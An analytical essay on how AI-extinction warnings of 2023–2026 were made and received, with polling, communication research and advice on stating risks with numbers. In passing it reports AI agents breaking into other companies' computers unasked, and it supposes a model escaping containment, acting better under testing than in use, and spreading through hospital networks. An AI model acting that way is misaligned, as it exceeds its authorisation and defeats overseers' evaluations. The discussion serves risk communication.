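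Some of Sharp's (2026) arguments against the September warnings in *Some of All Fears* are only about the people giving them. Calling AI leaders "jittery and off-putting", for example, is not evidence about the risk. But Sharp also points out that biological weapons are hard to make, that launching nuclear weapons requires several people, and that many banks keep backups disconnected from their networks. Anyone can check these claims, and they are good reasons to doubt the simplest disaster stories.

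Sharp is less convincing in calling the fears unfalsifiable. Amodei warned in September that agents might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, so people can check that warning by September 2027. Sharp also cites Amodei's 2025 warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, but it is too early to count that as a failure.

### The two statements of 2023

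In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks earlier, so he might have gained if his rivals had paused. That can't explain why Bengio signed, since he had no competing company.

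The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, followed in May with a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field. Signing was easy for the companies because the statement did not require them to do anything.

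European politicians cited both statements. In April a group of members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, wrote that they found parts of the pause letter alarmist but agreed with its core message. They promised to add rules for the most powerful models to the AI Act. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction sentence in her annual speech and proposed an international panel of experts on AI. But EU legislators were discussing rules for general-purpose AI before either statement, so the statements may have strengthened an existing plan rather than started one.

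### The July letter

The 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* came from inside the AI companies and had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for slowing down automated AI research.

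Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed it, so their employees risked little by signing, and the signatures are fairly weak evidence about how dangerous AI is. They are better evidence for the letter's claim that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, because chief scientists are well placed to know this. Investors might reward a company for saying so, but METR's November assessment later gave the claim some outside support.

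The letter may also have made later warnings easier. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. An employee who worries in private may keep quiet for fear of being alone, but that fear makes less sense after more than a thousand colleagues have signed a letter.

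### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that a solution might require costly steps, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

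Earlier resignations with similar warnings drew far fewer views. By paddo's count, Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had reached about 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) says that 100 million people saw Coxon's posts, but X counts views, and one person can account for several. Attention faded quickly. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that the thread had 173 million views by 25 September, so nearly all of them came in the first five days.

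Coxon wrote that executives "express fear privately" and choose milder words for the press, which an employee might well observe. But he had less experience of Anthropic than "three years" suggests, because he joined only in 2026, and accounts of his time there range from six weeks to four months. He also had no special knowledge of what a superintelligence would do. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) quotes him telling CBS News that it would be "smart enough to kill us", which describes its abilities but doesn't explain why it would want to.

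He made a financial sacrifice to say this. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he lost his equity in Anthropic by leaving, and Free Press Journal reports that he left two months before it was due to vest. Karpf replies that he would probably soon have another well-paid job in AI safety. The sacrifice may therefore be smaller than it looks, but shares in Anthropic shortly before it went public are still a lot to give up for attention.

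Sceptics noticed that the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared. The timing shows that Coxon planned the announcement, as many people would if they wanted to be heard, but it has no bearing on whether he was right.

The replies were more unusual than the resignation. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and gave the estimate of more than 10% that Shendruk later criticised. Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and Pachocki wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution". Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, in which people reveal what they privately think once they see others doing so. paddo argues that the cascade explains the enormous audience. This is plausible, though a striking first post and newspaper coverage must have helped.

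These confirmations are better evidence than the resignation alone, because the people giving them still had jobs to lose and one of them, Hubinger, leads the company's alignment research. They support Coxon's description of what people inside the companies believe much more than they support the belief itself, since the researchers had largely the same information and may share the same assumptions.

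The warning also became starker as it spread. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, summarises Hubinger as saying that Anthropic has "no plan yet". In paddo's account, Hubinger wrote that the company was trying its best but had no plan that was "clearly on track". Having a plan that may fail is worrying, but it is different from having no plan.

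### Amodei's reply

In his essay on pacing the frontier, published on 12 September, Amodei shared Coxon's worry about self-improving AI but rejected a halt to training. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In paddo's view the agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", because Amodei accepted the diagnosis and kept building.

That judgment came too early. Anthropic did more than agree, since it brought in embedded evaluators that autumn and delayed a training run in November. But paddo correctly identifies the real disagreement. Coxon thought a private company should not decide when to start building self-improving AI, while Amodei thought Anthropic could responsibly continue at a slower pace. The size of the danger alone does not establish either position.

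A chief executive's agreement with a critic is stronger evidence than another general warning. Amodei could easily have repeated the company's statement to CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. But he may have wanted to keep the trust of employees who sided with Coxon, so agreeing may have partly served his own interest.

### Trump's changing remarks

On 14 September President Trump called fears that AI would take over the world a "hoax". About the same time, the White House reposted a Pentagon message calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism", according to Johnston.

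Trump's tone then changed several times. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord with the AI companies. On 4 October he created a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that although AI's "bad elements" need careful management, "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

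Trump's statements changed more than his policy. The accord is voluntary, and in late November he still opposed any binding rules. We can learn little about the danger from these statements, because he gave little evidence for either the dismissal or the concession. A president's remarks are much better evidence of what the government will do. A company that heard "hoax" in September could reasonably have expected no federal law soon, and the later remarks gave it only slightly more reason to expect one.

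### The backlash and who pays for it

Critics of AI safety groups became much more active after Coxon's resignation. Some accused the groups of running a paid campaign for left-wing causes, or of helping OpenAI and Anthropic entrench their power. Johnston, who runs a watchdog group that campaigns against AI companies' conduct, used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X. He sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or criticising METR, and found that each became sharply more frequent after 8 September.

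Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the AI industry or the White House. They included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and political groups such as Leading the Future, which the firm helps to fund. Others had no known connection to the industry, and a few were left-wing critics who see the safety warnings as industry hype.

This is good evidence that industry-linked accounts promoted the backlash, but weaker evidence that they coordinated it, because anyone who sincerely disagreed with Coxon had a reason to post more that week. Johnston looked for accounts making these attacks, so his sample can't show what share of all the criticism came from the industry. To compare the two sides fairly, someone would have to apply the same method to the accounts that promoted Coxon's warning.

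Both sides have wealthy backers, as Johnston acknowledges. Leading the Future raised about $125 million in 2025, with large contributions from Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Much of the money for AI safety research has come from the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

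The AI industry funds more than one side of this debate. OpenAI endorsed the July letter while its president was a major donor to a group fighting state regulation. Anthropic pays for political work in favour of rules that it would have to follow itself, but that might also suit it better than its rivals. The funding explains why people hear some arguments so often and is a reason to check each side's claims more carefully, but it isn't evidence of which arguments are right.

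### The November statement against Anthropic

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement's main complaint is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

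The signers disagree about AI in general. They included safety researchers, accelerationists who want AI to develop faster, Max Tegmark and Steven Pinker. One signer might expect extinction and believe Anthropic is taking a terrible risk, while another might find that fear absurd but object that Anthropic says one thing and does another. We therefore can't infer much from the number of signatures about how many experts expect a catastrophe.

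Most signatories had no inside access, but they didn't need it for this complaint. Anthropic's policy change and its warnings are public, so readers can judge the inconsistency themselves. Whether readers think it makes the company unsafe depends on how far they accept Anthropic's argument against stopping on its own.

### Sequence and cause

Several decisions came soon after a prominent statement, but the people who made them usually gave other reasons.

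| Decision | Statement shortly before it | Reason the decision-makers gave |
|---|---|---|
| **EU legislators promise rules for powerful models (April 2023)** | The pause letter | They cited the letter |
| **Amodei proposes pacing (12 September 2026)** | Coxon's resignation | Faster AI research and the attack by OpenAI's agents |
| **OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (reported 28 September 2026)** | Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay | Poor results in alignment tests |
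| **Anthropic delays pretraining (30 November 2026)** | The statement against Anthropic | Better security and alignment |

Only the European legislators credited a statement for their decision. The reasons others gave for their decisions don't prove that statements had no effect, because a company has little incentive to admit that it gave in to a critic. But there are also signs that the changes had already begun. Anthropic had paused some training in the summer, before Coxon resigned. Trump had ordered a voluntary review of frontier models in June, so the White House had some interest in safety months before he called the fears a hoax. According to paddo, Senator Bernie Sanders was already drafting a bill to pause AI development when the thread appeared.

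The main rival explanation is the hacking incidents, which worried Coxon, Amodei and legislators at the same time. All of them might have acted in September even if nobody had resigned. To isolate the effect of the resignation, researchers would need evidence such as drafts of a bill or company plans from just before and just after 8 September. Without it, the most reasonable conclusion is that Coxon's thread drew attention to a problem that people with power had already started to address, and perhaps made them act sooner.

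### Whether extinction talk crowds out other worries

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the distraction argument with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present problems such as bias, or about AI's benefits. Participants then rated their concern about various risks.

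The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. In every group, people worried more about present harms than about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked a convenient result afterwards.

The experiments leave part of the argument untested. Reading a few headlines is different from seeing weeks of constant coverage. Survey respondents can also worry about as many things as they like, but a legislature has limited time, so a hearing on extinction might still displace one on discrimination. The experiments also predate the warnings of autumn 2026.

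Polling from that autumn points the same way. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that even after three weeks of headlines about extinction, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own.

### Polls before and after September

Americans were uneasy about AI long before Coxon resigned. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows the share more concerned than excited rising from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and at 52% again in June 2026. The rise coincided with the two open letters, but also with the arrival of ChatGPT, which many more people noticed. In early 2026, 65% already thought the government had done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026).

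Fear of extinction was also growing. YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% that June. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov poll in which 53% said AI was "somewhat" or "very" likely to destroy humanity. The October figure is higher partly because the question was different, since people can think an event fairly likely without saying it concerns them, or be concerned about one they think unlikely.

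The table compares polls on similar questions from before and after 8 September 2026.

| Opinion | Before | After | Same pollster and question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI will do more harm than good in daily life** | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | Yes |
| **AI is developing too fast** | 59% (January 2026) | 64% (24–28 September 2026) | No |
| **AI may destroy humanity** | 53% say it is likely (October 2025) | 63% see at least a moderate risk (13–15 September 2026) | No |

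The first row is the best evidence because Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) had asked the same question in March. That row shows no increase. The question is about daily life, though, so people could become more afraid of a distant catastrophe without changing their answer.

The other rows are hard to interpret. The January figure in the second row comes from a Fox News poll, reported in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. The September figure comes from a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Two polls with margins of error of about three points each can differ by about four points by chance, so a five-point rise is barely larger than the noise, and the two polls also asked different questions.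 In the third row, "moderate risk" is a lower threshold than "likely", which could account for the whole increase.

The warnings probably did more to make people think about AI than to change their opinions of it. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research, a firm that works for Democrats, in which the importance people gave to AI rose more in one week than in the previous year. This can matter a great deal in politics, because a legislator may ignore what most voters want on an issue they rarely think about but respond once they start asking questions.

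The wording of a poll can also make support for drastic measures look larger or smaller. When the *Politico* poll asked people to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow AI rather than stop it. Anyone who quotes the 48% as support for a halt should mention that many of those people might have preferred a slowdown if the poll had offered one.

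Public concern is also more politically divided than the overall figures show. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. In mid-September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Trump's dismissal may have widened this gap, but liberals could also have become more worried because they distrust the technology executives who support him. Americans agree more about remedies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

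## Stating a risk in public without exaggerating or minimising it

Hubinger's "within the next decade" became 2030 when a critic repeated it, and a plan that might fail became "no plan". Speakers can't prevent every distortion, but they can leave less for others to guess. Anyone who warns or reassures the public about AI should do eight things:

1. Name the harm, including who would suffer it and how badly.
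2. Explain how it would come about.
3. Give the time span, with an end date.
4. Give the probability as a number with a range, and say whether it assumes new precautions.
5. Describe the evidence, separating what people have observed from what the speaker infers.
6. Give the best reason to doubt the estimate.
7. Propose an action and say who can take it.
8. Say what finding would raise or lower the estimate.

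The harm, the date and the probability belong in one sentence, so that it is hard to quote one without the others. Together they give listeners what they need for the six questions about warnings and for the break-even formula. Someone who believes the risk is as high as 40% should say so, and add that most forecasters disagree.

### Fear and a way to act

Many warnings about AI are fear appeals, which try to persuade people by describing what will happen to them if they don't act. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments, mostly about health, on 248 groups totalling about 27,000 people. On average, a more frightening message moved people towards its recommendation by 0.29 standard deviations. This means a random person who saw the message would have about a 58% chance of being more persuaded than one who didn't. With no effect, the chance would be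 50%.

The effect of frightening messages was 0.43 when they told people that they could do what was recommended or that it would work, and 0.21 when they did not. This is the main support for proposing an action, although the studies may have differed in other ways. Making a message more frightening seems to help only up to a point. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, high fear did no better than moderate fear (−0.05, 95% CI −0.34 to 0.24), though the interval includes both a modest benefit and a modest harm.

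These results may not carry over fully to AI. A vaccine protects the person who takes it, but a letter to a legislator helps only if many other people write and the resulting law works. Fear appeals also had about half as much effect on repeated actions as on one-off ones, and political campaigns require repeated effort. People don't always do what they say they will, either. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviews 54 articles and finds that fear often changed attitudes and intentions, but the only study that measured behaviour found no difference in how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

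### Tests of AI messages

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an experiment from Johanna's master's dissertation at Oxford, in which 1,200 Americans read either no article or one of three about AI catastrophe. One article covered only the dangers, another stressed promising work to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. After reading it, 9% called the risk extremely high, against 2% of those who read nothing, but readers also found this article less credible. All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator, and belief that regulation would work seemed to matter at least as much as fear. The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause the most. Each tone had only one article, so something else about the articles may explain the differences, and Johanna urges caution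 about the results.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared topics rather than tones. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked which message in each set was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst. The researchers, who want to mobilise the public, suggest that people reject reminders of their own death. The ranking may be right, but this explanation is doubtful because Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several predictions from the same theory and found no support for any of them.

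A British trial had a similar result. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the trial, which the research group Social Change Lab ran with 3,467 adults. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial measured behaviour as well as opinions. But according to the same post, the campaign group ControlAI used extinction warnings to win over more than a hundred members of Parliament, so the best subject may depend on the audience.

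These tests show what moves people, not what is most dangerous. A speaker may reasonably choose which real harm to talk about, but someone who fears extinction and campaigns about data centres' water use may only get a law about water. The post's answer is that laws can be expanded later. Britain's Online Safety Act followed public anger over the death of a teenager, Molly Russell, and ministers have since extended it to new harms. An AI law could expand in the same way, but a limit on water use would not give anyone the power to test a model.

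Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends discussing present problems and future catastrophe together. In its focus groups, the case for safety rules appealed to both conservatives and liberals when it began with present problems such as job losses, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in and ended with future catastrophe. This order is easy to follow, but it can make job losses sound like evidence that a catastrophe is coming. A speaker who uses it should give separate evidence for each harm.

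Newcomers to AI risk most need to hear the reasons for doubt. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median risk estimate among 89 people at a Harvard event rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered them. The study had no comparison group, but a single event can evidently change a newcomer's estimate a great deal.

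### Ranges and trust

Speakers often worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people, which found that the effect on trust depends on how the uncertainty is expressed. Some participants read, for example, that Britain had 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group saw the figure with no range, but with a note that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows the combined effects on trust, in standard deviations.

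| | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| **Estimate with a numerical range** | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| **Estimate with a vague statement of uncertainty** | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Giving a range for a number did not measurably reduce trust when 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw different versions of a real article. Keeping the central estimate alongside the range also helps. In one of the online experiments, people trusted the number less when they saw only a range, but not when they saw both.

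Unlike unemployment figures, AI warnings are about the future. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested something closer to AI warnings, projections of Covid-19 deaths, on 2,309 people in Britain. Giving a range again had little effect on trust, but they cite an earlier study in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a range for future Covid deaths.

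AI estimates also differ in that they come from judgment instead of counting and have wider ranges. The widest range in the unemployment experiments, 17,000 to 215,000, was about thirteenfold, while a range of 0.5% to 20% for an AI catastrophe is fortyfold. Such a range may therefore reduce trust in the speaker somewhat more. It is still probably better than a vague statement, which also gives listeners nothing to compare with a break-even probability.

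Listeners may not know how to interpret the number either. In *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, Americans gave a median estimate of 5% for human extinction this century, but people thought the risk would have to be about 30% before preventing it became society's top priority. A speaker who cites a 5% risk should therefore explain how high the risk must be to justify the proposed action. In the earlier example, that threshold was 0.2% for three months of outside testing.

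### What "unlikely" means

Words such as "likely" are less precise than they seem. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), people who used Scottish avalanche forecasts took "likely" to mean anything from under 10% to 100%. The 19 forecasters also disagreed. Ten took it to mean 50% or less, and one thought it could mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche.

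The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. But the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (2019) reports that people's own interpretations matched the IPCC's definitions poorly, and that showing them the table of definitions helped only slightly. People tended to overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones. Scales also differ between organisations. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022) shows that NATO's "likely" covers 60% to 90%.

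When a public statement describes a risk in words, putting the number next to the word makes it clearer. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 924 people that compared several ways of showing the scale US intelligence agencies use. Readers understood the words much better only when the range appeared in the sentence itself, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Their interpretations then matched the scale 66% of the time, compared with 32% when they saw no numbers.

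Words like "unlikely" are almost useless for describing the risk of an AI catastrophe unless they come with numbers. The IPCC uses "unlikely" for any probability up to 33%, which includes both Hubinger's 10% estimate for extinction and the superforecasters' 0.38%. Even its lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", goes up to 1%, five times the threshold for outside testing.

The IPCC also rates its confidence in the evidence separately from the probability. Speakers about AI should do the same, so that people who hear "5%, with low confidence" know the figure could easily change. But they should not copy the IPCC's usual practice of giving probabilities only when confidence is high. They would then have to leave out the figure that officials need most, and staying silent until the evidence is nearly conclusive is a way of minimising a risk. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high*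 (2021) argues that even the IPCC should more often say that something is "more likely than not", a standard that courts use.

### False alarms and later warnings

After enough false alarms, people may ignore a true one, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%, which is serious but doesn't mean that people stopped listening to warnings.

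Results from other fields are mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* (2026) cites simulator studies in which drivers paid less attention to collision warnings after more false alarms, and others in which the number of false alarms made little difference.

False alarms are also unavoidable when missing a danger would be much worse. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (2019) recommends low alert thresholds for people who can tolerate false alerts, which is the logic of the break-even formula. Officials then have to keep the public's trust while being wrong most of the time. Several findings suggest how:

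- *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026) notes that people respond less mainly when they take alerts for yes-or-no predictions that keep failing. It recommends presenting an alert as a sign of raised risk.
- The psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people decide whether to salt roads before a possible frost. Slightly reducing the false alarms made no significant difference, but people followed the advice more often and made better decisions when they also saw the probability of freezing.
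- *Diagnostic tool or screening programme* (2020) argues that health officials should admit that some of the people they ask to isolate may not be infected. This prepares people for a second request.
- *Effectiveness of wireless emergency alerts for social distancing against COVID-19 in Korea* (2022) advises governments to explain a false alarm afterwards.

Weather forecasters issue many warnings, and the public usually learns within hours or days whether each was right. AI warnings are rarer and often cover decades, and a precaution may prevent the harm and make the warning look false. Even a perfectly calibrated speaker could seem unreliable, because if they give ten independent warnings of a 10% risk, there is a 35% chance that none of the harms occurs (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A speaker should therefore name findings that could change the estimate within a year or two, so that listeners have something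 to check.

### Two statements rewritten

Suppose a campaigner says, "AI will kill us all by 2030." The campaigner could use the LEAP experts' median forecasts and say instead:

> "Experts put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at about 0.1% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. It could happen if people lost control of systems much more capable than today's. This summer, AI agents broke into other companies' computers, which nobody had asked them to do. Their operators could still stop them, but we don't know whether more capable systems would resist. Governments should require outside testing before a company uses a new model, even internally. I would worry less if skilled testers tried to make these models escape and failed, and more if a model evaded a shutdown."

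The complacent statement is "There is no evidence of any danger." Suppose it comes from a company that has run 300 tests of a new model. The company could say instead:

> "Our new model might get out of our computers and break into someone else's. It never did so in 300 test runs, but it could still escape in up to about 1% of runs. We plan 2,000 internal runs by the end of March, so we expect between 0 and 20 escapes if we add no safeguards. The true number could be higher, because the model may behave better in tests than in real use. We will keep it off the internet, and an outside team will try to make it escape. If it gets out once, we will stop using it. If the team can't make it escape, we will lower our estimate."

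If the model escaped in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no escapes in 300 runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Seeing none is therefore good evidence against an escape rate much above 1%, but not against a lower one.

| Original words | New words | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| **"AI"** | "systems much more capable than today's" | Today's models probably couldn't do this |
| **"will"** | "about 0.1%" and "1%" | The evidence does not support certainty |
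| **"us all"** | "more than a tenth of humanity" | The experts forecast this event, not extinction |
| **"by 2030"** | "by 2030" | The date was already clear |
| **"no evidence"** | "never did so in 300 test runs" | Listeners can see how hard the company looked |
| **"any danger"** | "get out of our computers and break into someone else's" | These tests covered only one danger |

Both speakers also added evidence, a reason for doubt, an action and a finding that would change their minds. The campaigner still asks for a new law, and the company can still use its model. If the campaigner has room for only one sentence, it could be, "Experts put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.1% to 1%, so governments should require outside testing now."

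### Speaking in an emergency

One objection to stating risks carefully is that precise estimates don't move people to act in an emergency. If AI is about to cause a catastrophe, people may ignore an accurate speaker, while an exaggeration might save lives.

But exaggeration may gain little, since high fear did no better than moderate fear in the experiments, and exaggerating can make people less willing to listen later. Suppose that claiming certain doom by 2030 makes 10% more of the public respond now, but 10% fewer respond to warnings once the date has passed. If progress is rapid, LEAP's medians imply about a 1% risk of catastrophe by 2030 and a further 9% by 2100, so the lost response would matter about nine times as much as the extra response. Someone who thinks the risk by 2030 is 50% would get a different answer, but has no need to exaggerate, because a 50% risk is frightening enough.

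The case for honesty is weaker if the early response to an exaggerated warning lasts. A law passed in 2027 because voters were frightened might still protect people in 2050. But it might also be a bad law, or legislators might repeal it when the forecast fails. The failed forecast would also damage the credibility of other people who warn about AI.

In an emergency, officials should start with what people need to do. *What it Takes to Get Passed On* (2015) reports that the content and style of official warnings most strongly determine whether people protect themselves in time. If an AI agent were spreading through hospital networks, officials should first tell hospitals which systems to disconnect, then say what they know and when they will give an update. They can give probabilities an hour later, but they should not claim to know more than they do.
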